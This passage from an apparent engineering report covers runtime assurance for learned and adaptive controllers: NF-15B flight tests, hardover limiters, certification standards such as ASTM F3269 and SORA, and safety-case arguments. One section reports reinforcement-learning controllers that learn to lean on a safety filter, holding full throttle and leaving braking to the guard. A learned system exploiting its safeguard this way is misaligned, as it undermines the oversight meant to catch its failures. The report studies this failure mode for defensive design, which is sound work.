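The engineers added two simpler restrictions. Each weight had a hard limit, and a "dead zone" stopped learning when errors were small. In the first version, they set the dead zones at 120% of the errors a healthy aircraft produced during moderately aggressive manoeuvres in simulation, so that the network would not keep adapting to ordinary flight.

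A mathematical proof guaranteed that the weights and the tracking error would stay bounded. But a bounded error can still be too large for comfortable or safe flight, and the proof did not cover computer faults. The network ran on a single research processor, while the aircraft's main flight control system had four redundant channels. The engineers worried most about a "hardover", in which a faulty network commands a control surface to move rapidly and stay there.

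### Why a cap worked where a late switch failed

The limits the pilot had selected were the first safeguard against a hardover. In simulation, Larson and colleagues made the network command a full pitch-up. The monitor disengaged the network when vertical acceleration reached 6 g, but the aircraft was already rotating, and acceleration peaked at about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the engineers judged the aircraft's response unacceptable, but the monitor never disengaged the network, because sideways acceleration did not reach its limit.

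A simple model explains the overshoot. Suppose that the fault makes the acceleration rise faster and faster from its normal 1 g, gaining k g per second in each second. After disengagement, the conventional controller slows the rise at a constant rate b. By the same arithmetic as for a braking car, the overshoot is

overshoot = (g level at disengagement − 1) × k/b

In the simulation, the acceleration rose by 5 g before disengagement and another 4.5 g afterwards, which gives a k/b of 0.9. The pilots had asked for disengagement transients of no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways from steady flight. To keep the peak to 3 g, the monitor would have to disengage the network at about 2.05 g. That would rule out the 3 g and 4 g turns that the pilots needed to fly.

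The engineers instead limited the network's command before it could build up much motion. Their "floating limiter" put a moving window around the command for each axis. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the control surfaces could move. The edges of the window followed the command slowly, so a command that kept changing in one direction soon reached an edge and could then change only as fast as the edge moved.

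When this happened, the limiter stopped the network from learning and started a timer. If the command was still at the edge after 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the aircraft reverted to conventional control. The limiter ran in the main flight control computers, so a fault in the research processor would not disable it.

The floating limiter held the simulated acceleration to about 2.3 g. Further simulations combined a hardover with a failure elsewhere on the aircraft.

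| Simulated hardover | Peak vertical acceleration without the floating limiter | Peak with it |
|---|---|---|
| In pitch, with disengagement at 6 g | 10.5 g | 2.3 g |
| With misbehaving canards (small forward wings) | 11 g | 2.5 g |
| With a jammed tail surface | 8.5 g | 2.5 g |

The limiter kept the predicted load on the forward fuselage with the misbehaving canards well below 80% of its design limit, the project's ceiling for flight. Without the limiter, the load exceeded 200%. The engineers checked other manoeuvres by running a separate simulation with a hardover at each half-second, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 simulations.

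In the simple model, the limiter reduces k by capping the size of a faulty command. It also responds to the command before the aircraft accelerates, so less motion has built up when conventional control returns. The limiter still disengaged the network, but that switch worked because the cap had already reduced the harm a short delay could do. This is a strong argument for making limited authority the main protection for a learned controller whose output can change quickly, with a switch as the backup.

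The evidence comes from simulation, because deliberately commanding a hardover in a piloted F-15 would be too dangerous. But Larson and colleagues published a comparison for a jammed tail surface in which the flight data matched the simulator well. The limiter also had drawbacks. Pilots could not pull the stick back faster than the window's edge could move, and with the largest simulated failures the limiter sometimes disengaged the network almost at once, when a large correction may have been appropriate.

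The floating limiter also handles a steady push better than oscillations, which were the main problem in the flight tests. A command that swings back and forth inside the window does not trigger it, because the engineers reasoned that such a command would not push in one direction long enough to cause trouble.

### Adaptation on and off in flight

In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report tests with a simulated jam of the left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. With one surface stuck, pulling the stick back produced only half the usual pitching force and rolled the aircraft. Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). With no failure, both rated precise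 formation flying at 2.

| Position of the jammed surface | Pilot A, adaptation off | Pilot A, adaptation on | Pilot B, adaptation off | Pilot B, adaptation on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal trim position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Adaptation brought no consistent improvement. Pilot A noticed a quicker response in pitch, but Pilot B twice experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's delayed responses reinforce each other. Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 on a second attempt with the network off, so part of any later improvement could come from practice.

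Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation largely to one weight, which fed roll information into the pitch controls. When they set it to zero in a computer model, the roll response looked normal again. A larger value for another weight would also have fixed the problem, but the network never learned it. Even during the oscillation, the roll errors stayed within the dead zone, where learning was turned off to prevent needless changes to the weights.

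The network did much better when the simulated failure made the aircraft less stable. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth describes tests in which engineers changed how the canards responded to the aircraft's angle to the airflow. More negative settings made the aircraft less stable. The table shows two safety margins calculated from the flight data. The first is how much of the controller's gain the aircraft could lose before becoming unstable. The second, the phase margin, is how much extra lag it could tolerate, measured in degrees of an oscillation's cycle.

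| Canard setting | Tolerable loss of gain, adaptation off | Tolerable loss of gain, adaptation on | Phase margin, adaptation off | Phase margin, adaptation on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not yet flown | 12° | Not yet flown |

Adaptation made little difference to the mildest failure but a large one to the worst failure it faced. This is the project's best flight evidence for having adaptation available. However, the margins apply to the controller only at one moment, because Bosworth had to treat the changing weights as constant to calculate them.

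The weights did not settle, particularly with the larger failures. When the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre without resetting them, they kept changing, and one weight reached its limit. These changes made the aircraft follow the reference model more closely, but they also raised the overall gain, which reduced the margin against high-frequency oscillation. The update law did not measure that margin, so, like the MH-96, it could respond to instability only after oscillations had begun.

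Burken, Hanson and colleagues explain in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* why the first version was prone to oscillation. One of the network's inputs included the conventional controller's own error correction, which was closely related to the learning signal. The two usually had the same sign, so the weight tended to grow in one direction. A delay of 50 to 62.5 milliseconds between the network and the flight computer made errors persist, which made the weight grow further. The resulting higher gain could then cause oscillations, which produced more error and made the weight grow even faster.

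The redesigned network left out that input. It also learned more slowly during aggressive manoeuvres, using the adaptation gain

G / (1 + BᵀRB)

where BᵀRB is a measure of the size of the inputs. If that measure is 4, the network learns at one-fifth of its normal speed. Every weight also decayed slightly at each update unless new errors supported it, and each axis had a single dead zone in place of a separate one for each input.

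With the stabilator jammed at its trim position, the average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without adaptation, worsened to 5 with the first network and improved to 3 with the redesigned one. In a test of banking from side to side, the largest roll-rate error fell from about 14 degrees per second without adaptation to 7 with the redesigned network. Burken and colleagues caution that definitive ratings would need more data. Still, both networks came with a proof of bounded weights and errors, and only the redesigned one improved on conventional control in formation flying, which suggests that much depends on the details of the update law.

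### Learning while a safeguard is in control

The F-15's limiter stopped learning when it detected trouble. Another approach switches off the learned controller's output but lets the controller keep learning. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2020), applies this to the Simplex design. After the backup takes over, the system retrains the neural controller to avoid the kind of command that caused the takeover, and later returns control to it.

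Retraining the controller could stop it from repeating the same mistake each time it regains control, and the safety guarantee still holds as long as the monitor and backup do not change. But retraining can make the controller worse in situations that the new training examples do not cover, so takeovers could become more frequent, even though each one is safe. Phan and colleagues tested the design on a rover driving among obstacles and on an artificial pancreas, which controls a patient's insulin.

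A controller can also learn to rely on the safeguard. Suppose a simulated car earns points for reaching a wall quickly and stopping before it. If a safety filter brakes whenever the car gets too close, the controller can earn the most points by holding full throttle and leaving the braking to the filter. The car never crashes in training, so the controller never learns to brake and would hit the wall without the filter.

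In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained agents with and without several kinds of safeguard, then tested them without the safeguards. Some of the agents trained with a safeguard had come to depend on it.

A controller's dependence on a safeguard matters even if the safeguard will always be present in service. As with Auto GCAS, the more often a controller needs rescuing, the sooner even a reliable safeguard will fail. Developers can discourage dependence by deducting points for each intervention, and can check for it by switching the safeguard off in simulation. Counting interventions during training also helps distinguish a safe controller from an unsafe one with a good safeguard, since both can have crash-free records.

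### Why online adaptation is hard to certify

Jacklin wrote in 2008 that the FAA had not certified any truly adaptive flight control system for civil airspace, and he attributed this to the lack of an agreed way to verify one. Some of the difficulties he described come from the mathematics of learning, so changing the rules would not remove them.

Developers of conventional controllers can state precise requirements, such as a minimum phase margin. But a phase margin describes a system with constant gains, so it loses its usual meaning when the gains keep changing. Developers also cannot require the network to learn the correct weights, because several combinations may work equally well, and there may be no correct combination for a given kind of damage.

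Good control can interfere with learning. As errors shrink, the measurements contain less information about the aircraft and relatively more noise, which the learning algorithm may start to fit. Engineers can add small deliberate movements to keep the measurements informative, but these make the flight less steady. Engineers can also turn learning off when errors are small, as the F-15's dead zones did, but this has the drawback that Pilot B experienced.

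Stability proofs give only limited assurance. Jacklin points out that the usual proofs, which use Lyapunov functions, do not establish how quickly a controller learns. A controller that is proven to settle eventually may still not settle before the aircraft crashes. The proofs also depend on a model of the aircraft, which may be wrong after damage. L1 adaptive control does provide guarantees with fast learning, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, but it too needs assumptions about how much the aircraft can change.

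Simulation can cover failures that would be too dangerous to try in flight, but the number of cases grows rapidly with the number of parameters. Testing five values of each of ten parameters requires 5¹⁰ runs, or nearly 9.8 million, which would take 113 days at one run a second. With 20 parameters, it would take about three million years. NASA researchers have therefore developed programs that search for the combinations most likely to cause instability. These programs find problems more efficiently than testing every combination, but if they find none, that is weaker evidence that the system is stable.

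Adaptation also makes redundancy harder. Safety-critical aircraft often compare the outputs of independently designed computers to detect a fault. Two healthy adaptive controllers can achieve the same result in different ways, so a difference in their outputs does not necessarily mean that either has failed.

Jacklin suggests that requiring the pilot to switch adaptation on might allow certification in a less demanding safety category, because the system would then count as an aid to the pilot. He mentions an existing autopilot with a button that levels the wings from as much as 75 degrees of roll, but it is only a partial precedent because it is not adaptive. Restricting adaptation to a narrow job is more promising, because engineers can then write specific requirements and test the system against them, although the system will help in fewer emergencies.

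### Adaptation in an emergency

A cautious switch may turn adaptation off just when the aircraft needs it. Adaptation does little for a healthy aircraft, and the damage that makes it useful may also push the aircraft past the normal limits on acceleration or roll rate. Bosworth gives the example of an aircraft lost in 1984 after its wings changed angle without a matching transfer of fuel, which changed its stability more than its control system could handle. He argues that an adaptive system might have adjusted to the change, but a monitor set for normal flight could have disengaged that system within moments.

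The F-15 results support this objection. In flight, adaptation helped most with the worst loss of stability it faced, and in simulations, the floating limiter was most likely to disengage too early during the largest failures. But engineers usually have the least evidence about how a controller will adapt in extreme conditions, and the X-15's adaptive controller made recovery impossible during an emergency.

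One response is to change the limits when the aircraft's condition changes. The floating limiter started with a tight window, widened it for three seconds after a simulated failure, and then used different settings once the aircraft had stabilised. This let the network make larger corrections after a failure while limiting its authority on a healthy aircraft. But the engineers had chosen the failures and tuned the limiter for each type and size. In real use, the aircraft would need a fault detector, and if the detector missed a failure, the limits would stay too tight.

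It may also be better to stop learning but keep what the controller has learned. If a network has spent two minutes compensating for a jammed tail surface, removing its correction would bring back the original problem and jolt the aircraft. Freezing the weights keeps the correction and prevents further drift. Freezing is a poor choice if the weights are causing the problem, as in Pilot B's oscillation, so the system still needs a way to remove the correction gradually.

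Whether a switch should revert to conventional control depends on how well the aircraft can fly without adaptation. Suppose that, after a certain kind of damage, conventional control would lose the aircraft 60% of the time and adaptive control 20% of the time. A switch that always reverted to conventional control would triple the losses compared with adaptive control. In the F-15 tests, conventional control could still fly the aircraft after every simulated failure, though only just at the most severe canard setting, so reverting to it was a reasonable recovery.

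Switching adaptation off does not protect an aircraft that conventional control can no longer keep in the air. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a system that directly adapts its control settings may have no usable backup if the adaptation becomes unstable. Its safety might then depend entirely on analysis completed before the flight. Capping the adaptive system's authority could still limit the effects of sudden faults, but the system would need enough authority to fly the damaged aircraft, which may also be enough to crash it.

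## What standards and regulators accept

The F-15's engineers could set their own limits on adaptation because they were flying a research aircraft. A company that wants to fly a learned controller over people's houses has to persuade a regulator, usually by following a standard. Standards record expert judgement about good practice, including how much of the burden of proof experts are willing to move from a learned component to the architecture around it. Compliance alone does not show how often a system will fail.

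### The runtime assurance standard

The standards body ASTM International publishes an aviation standard for runtime assurance called F3269. ASTM lists the 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, as active. It replaced a 2017 version. The standard was written with drones in mind, but parts of it may also suit crewed aircraft.

The standard calls the primary controller the "complex function". It can be a person, or any hardware or software that has not gone through accepted aerospace design practices, such as a neural network or a commercial autopilot. The designer surrounds it with an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor that looks for misbehaviour, one or more recovery functions that can take over, and a switch that passes on commands from exactly one source at a time.

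The input manager rejects impossible values and compares measurements with known patterns of behaviour. Such a check might have caught the false lidar readings that shut down Amazon's two drones in Oregon, since a drone cannot descend 200 feet in an instant.

Several of the standard's mandatory requirements address failures and near misses from earlier sections.

| Requirement | Case where it matters |
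|---|---|
| Account for every delay from sensor input to the end of the recovery | A car whose brakes take half a second to respond |
| Prevent harmful transients when control switches | The F-15's simulated hardovers |
| Have the recovery function's output ready when the monitor selects it | SOTER's 34 simulated crashes, in which the recovery function ran too late |
| Detect and handle failures in the safeguard's own components | Auto GCAS, which does not act if a subsystem it needs has failed |

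The designer must also work out where the safeguard is effective. Let R be all the conditions in which at least one recovery function is assured to keep the aircraft safe, and M all those in which at least one monitor is assured to detect misbehaviour. Then

coverage = R ∩ M

which means the conditions that belong to both. Suppose a drone can land itself in winds of up to 10 metres per second, day or night, but its monitor relies on a camera that works only by day. The coverage is then daylight with winds of up to 10 metres per second. The designer must keep the drone within those conditions, even if its primary controller flies well at night.

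The formula does not show that the monitor acts early enough. A monitor that detects trouble 20 metres from a boundary could count towards M, and a recovery function that needs 33 metres to stop the drone could count towards R, yet the drone would still cross the boundary. Under a separate requirement, the designer must set the monitor's threshold so that the whole recovery, including detection and switching, stays within the safety limits.

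Some of ASTM's other provisions are only recommendations. Designers "should" prevent chatter, set an acceptable false-alarm rate, and avoid using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function. There is a good case for making the last mandatory because, as with Auto GCAS, safety depends on how often the system has to override the primary controller, and no numbered requirement limits this. The aircraft's wider safety assessment would have to identify any overreliance on runtime assurance.

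### What the complex function no longer has to prove

Aviation sorts software and electronics into five design assurance levels, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions whose failure has no effect on safety. Higher levels require more evidence under the standards DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware.

*ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including staff of the German Aerospace Center, the FAA and Boeing, explains how runtime assurance redistributes this work. If the complex function would have needed level A, the components that guard it need level A instead. The paper describes a revision of the standard that ASTM was still balloting, and the final text is less specific. It requires the "necessary" level, as determined by a safety assessment, which still starts from the harm the complex function could do.

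In return, the complex function does not need the usual DO-178C or DO-254 evidence. A designer could use a car component with a long service record or a product whose source code is unavailable, and could upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This large concession only helps if someone can build a monitor and recovery function simple enough to reach level A. That seems realistic for a drone that must stay over farmland, but less so for a car whose monitor needs a neural network to recognise pedestrians.

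The German Aerospace Center's example is closer to the farmland case. In ALAADy, its study of low-altitude cargo delivery, runtime assurance enforces a geofence around a small uncrewed aircraft. If the aircraft crosses the geofence, the system ends the flight to keep it away from populated areas.

ASTM's publication of F3269 does not oblige any regulator to accept it. The FAA can formally accept an industry standard, as it did in *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2022) for an ASTM standard on broadcasting a drone's identity. It appears to have issued no comparable notice for F3269. FAA staff helped write F3269, but a manufacturer would probably still need the agency's agreement to use it on each project.

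Europe has assessed F3269 but has not formally adopted it. *SHEPHERD D4.3 Final Report* (Ducci, 2024) describes a project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that compared 47 standards, including F3269, with more than 550 requirements for drones and their airspace. Existing standards fully covered 19% of the requirements and partly covered another 28%. The project found no suitable standard for 43%, and the rest did not need one. The findings do not bind EASA. Ducci attributes the gaps mainly to experts having written most of the standards before the rules existed.

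### How Europe grades containment

European regulators give more definite credit for keeping a drone inside a boundary. Operators of medium-risk flights use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) incorporates SORA edition 2.5 as an accepted way of complying with EU law. The target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, which EASA chose so that drones would pose no more risk to bystanders than crewed aircraft do.

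SORA divides the surroundings of a flight into three zones. The operational volume is the space in which the operator plans to keep the drone. The ground risk buffer surrounds this volume and is where the drone should come down if it leaves the volume. This buffer is similar to the distance ε that Safeguard calculates. The adjacent area lies beyond the buffer, and a drone might reach it after a loss of control.

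Containment can have low, medium or high robustness. Robustness combines integrity (how much protection a measure provides) with assurance (how the operator proves it). According to EASA (2023), low assurance requires a declaration, and medium assurance also requires supporting data. High assurance generally requires a competent third party to check the evidence.

Britain has its own version of SORA, and the table summarises the integrity requirements in the UK CAA's *Containment requirements*.

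| Criterion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in the operational volume | Basic | Basic | Stricter |
| Ending the flight after leaving it | Basic | Basic | Basic |
| Defining the ground risk buffer | Basic | Stricter | Same as medium |
| Staying in the ground risk buffer | None | Required | Same as medium |

Moving from medium to high therefore makes only one of the four criteria technically stricter. Most of the extra effort goes into proving that the same protection works. All three levels require some means of ending the flight, whereas the FAA's proposed restrictions over critical sites rely on penalties.

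### Deriving a containment level

CAA Norway's *Containment Calculation* sets the width of the adjacent area at the distance the drone could fly in three minutes, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. For a drone with a top speed of 30 metres per second, the width is 5.4 kilometres. A drone half as fast would cover 2.7 kilometres, so the 5-kilometre minimum would apply.

The operator then enters the drone's size, the population density of the adjacent area, and the size of any outdoor gatherings within a kilometre of the operational volume. For drones of up to three metres, the operator also states whether buildings would shelter people from an impact. The last input is the operation's SAIL, SORA's rating, from I to VI, of how much evidence of safety the flight needs. The aerospace company Safran cited a baseline of one loss of control per 100 flight hours for SAIL II, in comments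 that EASA published on an earlier proposal. Drones at higher SAILs must be more reliable, so they should need less containment for the same surroundings.

Operators read the required level from tables, but a simplified calculation shows the reasoning. DCRO's *Probability of a UAS flyaway* (2025), a paper from a Dutch drone association, quotes JARUS as assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance that a drone with low containment leaves its operational volume. If this is treated as a rate per flight hour, and the means of ending the flight then fails one time in ten, the drone flies away once in 10,000 hours. Meeting the target of one death per million hours then requires that no more than one flyaway in 100 kills somebody.

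Suppose also that the falling drone endangers anyone within a 20-square-metre area. The expected number of deaths per crash is the population density multiplied by that area.

| People per square kilometre | Expected deaths per flyaway | Deaths per million hours, low containment | Deaths per million hours if flyaways are ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
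| 5,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

On these assumptions, low containment is enough up to about 500 people per square kilometre. Near a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, the operator would need containment that makes flyaways ten times rarer, called medium in this example. If buildings protected nine people in ten, low containment would be enough near the town too.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed probabilities, which DCRO disputes. In Unmanned Airspace's *Dutch RPAS association finds flyaway risk is significantly less than previously accepted*, the association calls medium and high containment "excessive" and argues that a flight termination system makes a drone less safe, because the system is far more likely to fail than the drone is to leave its volume.

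DCRO represents the operators who would pay for the equipment, but the objection is worth taking seriously. A termination system that brings the drone down needlessly ten times for every flyaway it prevents would still reduce harm if a crash inside the planned area is less than a tenth as likely to hurt someone as a crash outside it. That is plausible for a flight over fields beside a town, but not for one over the town itself. The compulsory, uniform accident statistics that DCRO proposes across the EU would help settle the dispute.

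Regulators have also disagreed with one another. Under the earlier containment rules, Switzerland's aviation office (FOCA) and CAA Norway each published an alternative way of deciding when a flight needed stronger containment. FOCA's is set out in *UAS AltMoC–001 SORA Containment Risk Assessment*.

### Fixed models and models that keep learning

SORA's containment criteria apply whether or not a drone uses machine learning. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, addresses the learned component itself. It distinguishes "learned AI", which stays fixed in operation, from "learning AI", which continues to change. The roadmap sets out principles and plans, and is not a rule.

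The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for fixed models, because they require any system, however it is built, to perform its intended function and to keep its failures acceptably rare or harmless. Its detailed guidance on software and hardware is inadequate, because engineers cannot trace a network's weights back to requirements. The agency wants to develop new methods through individual projects, starting with those where the stakes are low. For small drones, it suggests that assurance level D, the second lowest, may be appropriate even for systems that could cause a loss of control.

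A manufacturer can retrain a fixed model on data from service, but each new version must go through safety assurance, which limits the easy upgrades that F3269 is meant to allow. This requirement is compatible with F3269 if an update needs only brief evidence when a strong safeguard surrounds the model. The FAA calls for methods proportional to the revision, but it has not said how much a runtime monitor would reduce the evidence required.

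Nobody can approve in advance each version of a model that learns in operation. The FAA treats the assurance of such models as a research topic and suggests they may need new regulations, such as requirements for active performance monitoring or recurrent certification. This is consistent with the difficulties Wilkinson and colleagues described in a 2016 study for the agency.

F3269 offers a possible route through an example, contributed by FAA software specialist Mike Vukas, of an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a recovery function takes over, and the pilot can disconnect both. The example is in a non-mandatory appendix, so it illustrates a design engineers could propose and does not amount to FAA approval.

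EASA has also started with fixed models. Its March 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves online learning for later. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more formal provisions. Drafts up to 2025 of ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE, similarly limited the first edition to models that developers train on labelled examples and freeze before use.

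The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows more change to medical devices after approval. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency's final guidance, from December 2024, covers changes that software makes automatically.

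Suppose a company sells software that detects bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners as long as the software still detects 95% of the bleeds in a set of test scans. The minimum has to be fixed, because if each version only had to come within one percentage point of the previous one, ten updates could lower detection from 95% to 85% without breaking the plan. Like the F-15's limits on its adaptive weights, the plan allows change within a range that people have examined beforehand. But a hospital scan rarely requires a response within a tenth of a second, so the FDA's approach does not transfer directly to a flight controller that retunes itself in the air.

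### Three ways to tolerate a wrong output

The 2022 edition of the Safety Critical Systems Club's guidance, which applies to any industry, lists objectives for developers to meet. One is that the system must tolerate incorrect outputs. The club expects even the best machine-learning components to make errors at a rate orders of magnitude higher than conventional safety-critical software, and it describes three architectures for handling those errors.

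A validity checker, written as conventional software, can examine each output and make the component retry if the output is wrong. This is simple, but a fixed network gives the same answer to the same image, so the retry needs a different input, such as the next camera frame. A checker that catches dangerous outputs without rejecting too many good ones is also difficult to write.

A system can instead run several learned components and take a majority vote. If three classifiers each err on 1% of images and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about one image in 3,400. If a fifth of each classifier's errors occur on difficult images that all three misclassify, the majority is wrong on about one image in 460, more than seven times as often. The club warns that shared training data can cause such overlap, which Knight and Leveson also found in conventional programs.

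The remaining architecture is essentially Simplex, with a learned component as the primary controller and conventional software as the backup. The club thinks much of the assurance could come from the conventional software and the switch, so the learned component would need less. But the switch works like the validity checker and is just as hard to design.

Two further objectives for adaptation are to prevent inappropriate or unauthorised changes and to ensure that the system behaves appropriately before, during and after each change. For example, a developer could define a set of situations and require a minimum performance in every one before releasing an update. A car could accept updates only when it is parked, empty and switched off, and return to its last good version if an update fails. The club admits that testing protects against a loss of performance much better in common situations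 than in rare ones.

In the 2022 edition, the club describes the justification for its objectives as more theoretical than practical and does not yet consider them "proven through use", although several projects have applied them. A newer edition, Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), has the same general aim. The objectives are voluntary, and developers still have to discuss certification with their industry's regulator.

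### A safety case for both sides of the boundary

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes how to organise the evidence into an assurance case. The University of York team first issued it in 2022. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the stage on verification.

SACE divides the safety argument into two claims, that the system is sufficiently safe within its defined operating context and that it remains so outside that context. The second claim is particularly useful for a system that relies on a boundary, because floods and power cuts can change the conditions around a vehicle that is still on its approved streets. Besides a map of permitted streets, a robotaxi company would need evidence that its cars recognise a flooded road, move safely out of autonomous operation, and can minimise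 risk until conditions improve.

The guidance also requires developers to look for common-cause failures throughout development, and to justify both the list of hazards and the measures against them. The list matters because a monitor protects only against the hazards its designers specified, as Tsai and Hariri's driving simulations showed.

SACE covers work on a single autonomous system before deployment, and York has separate guidance for machine-learning components. SACE also assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues describe defining it as extremely challenging, because people may tolerate different levels of risk from autonomous and conventional systems, and because autonomy can introduce new dangers while reducing old ones.

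## Can the safety case rest mainly on architecture?

The drone standard F3269 lets a manufacturer use a planner without the usual software evidence if a well-assured safeguard surrounds it. Bloomfield and Rushby examine the reasoning behind such arrangements in their 2024 report on AI assurance, revised in June 2025, and distinguish two perspectives. Under the dependability perspective, engineers trust the learned component as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems that they can assure by conventional methods. Under the trustworthiness perspective, they try to assure the learned component itself through careful training, testing, analysis and built-in restrictions.

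Few real safety cases would rely purely on either perspective. A drone company might give its planner no credit for safety and rely on a geofence that cuts the motors. Or it might also argue that the planner rarely approaches the boundary, so the geofence seldom has to act. The more the company's case relies on the planner behaving well, the closer it moves to the trustworthiness perspective.

### The best case for dependability

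The argument for dependability starts from the limits of testing. If a system has run for 10,000 hours without a failure and engineers know nothing else about it, Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance of another 10,000 failure-free hours at about one in two. If the engineers had good reason before the test to be 95% confident that the system contained no faults, the same result would let them expect about 100,000 more failure-free hours.

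Engineers can reach that kind of confidence in a program that compares a position with a polygon, but not yet in a network with millions of weights. An hour of testing is therefore more useful on the guard, meaning a runtime monitor and the response it triggers, than on the network.

Nuclear power stations already use this kind of layered design. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system steps in to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if it leaves that range. Only the shutdown system has to support the full safety claim. The other two layers make disruptive and expensive shutdowns rare.

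Designers can also change the task until a simple guard is enough. An autonomous shuttle bus needs elaborate perception if it shares the road with other traffic, but not if it runs on an isolated track. In their 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby call on policymakers to encourage or require such architectural measures in high-risk uses, and to judge the deployed system rather than the AI model alone.

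### The best case for trustworthiness

The main difficulty for the dependability perspective is that many guards, such as one for a self-driving car, need machine learning to perceive the world. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore concede that systems with such guards need both perspectives.

Automatic emergency braking illustrates the problem. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes it as a classical control system with a simple sensor such as radar. Engineers can assure it strongly for a narrow job, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. But a US government study sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, and in tests by the American Automobile Association, current systems were useless against sideways collisions at intersections.

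Emergency braking can also be too harsh. Even if a planner correctly identifies an object as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the guard might brake hard and cause a rear-end collision. A guard with better perception could change lanes earlier instead, but it would need machine learning.

A guard that relies on the primary controller's perception shares its mistakes. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across its path. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle to unknown, and never correctly predicted where she was going. A guard that used the same list of moving objects would have had no better information.

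Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements of perception, planning and guards. The table simplifies five of them.

| Arrangement | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and planning with no guard | No |
| A conventional guard that relies on the same learned perception | No, because both miss the same objects |
| A conventional guard that relies on two different perception systems combined | Weakly |
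| A conventional backup with its own conventional sensors | Yes, for the hazards it covers |
| The two preceding arrangements together | Yes, for the same hazards, with fewer harsh interventions |

Combining different perception systems helps, but nobody can say by how much, because some scenes are hard for every system. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels, as happened in the Cruise crash.

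Monitors also cannot make up for a poor network. In the runway study by Dario and colleagues, three monitors together caught only about half of the network's errors and rejected many correct answers. Halving the network's error rate would have improved safety about as much, without the false alarms.

Yet the trustworthiness perspective lacks a precise specification to verify against. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) explains that developers train perception networks on examples because they cannot precisely specify, say, a pedestrian. Without a specification, they cannot formally prove that the network recognises pedestrians. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) starts from the learned component but still concludes that the component cannot reach the required guarantee alone, and recommends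 running a monitor alongside it.

A workable compromise is to rely on learned components only for easy tasks. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a car several simple guards, each designed for one setting, such as highway driving or city traffic, and a selector that activates the right one. The selector would probably need machine learning, but telling a highway from a city street is much easier than tracking every pedestrian, so testing and analyzing the selector might provide enough assurance.

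### What a nearly perfect guard is worth

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) offers a way to calculate how much a simple guard adds to a system's reliability. The work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One contains about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The other is hard-wired and "possibly perfect", the paper's term for a system so simple that it might have no design faults.

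Suppose the complex system fails on one demand in 10,000, where a demand is an occasion on which it must act. Suppose also that there is one chance in 1,000 that the simple guard is imperfect, meaning that it contains at least one fault that could make it fail. Then

chance that both fail on a demand ≤ 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

or one in ten million.

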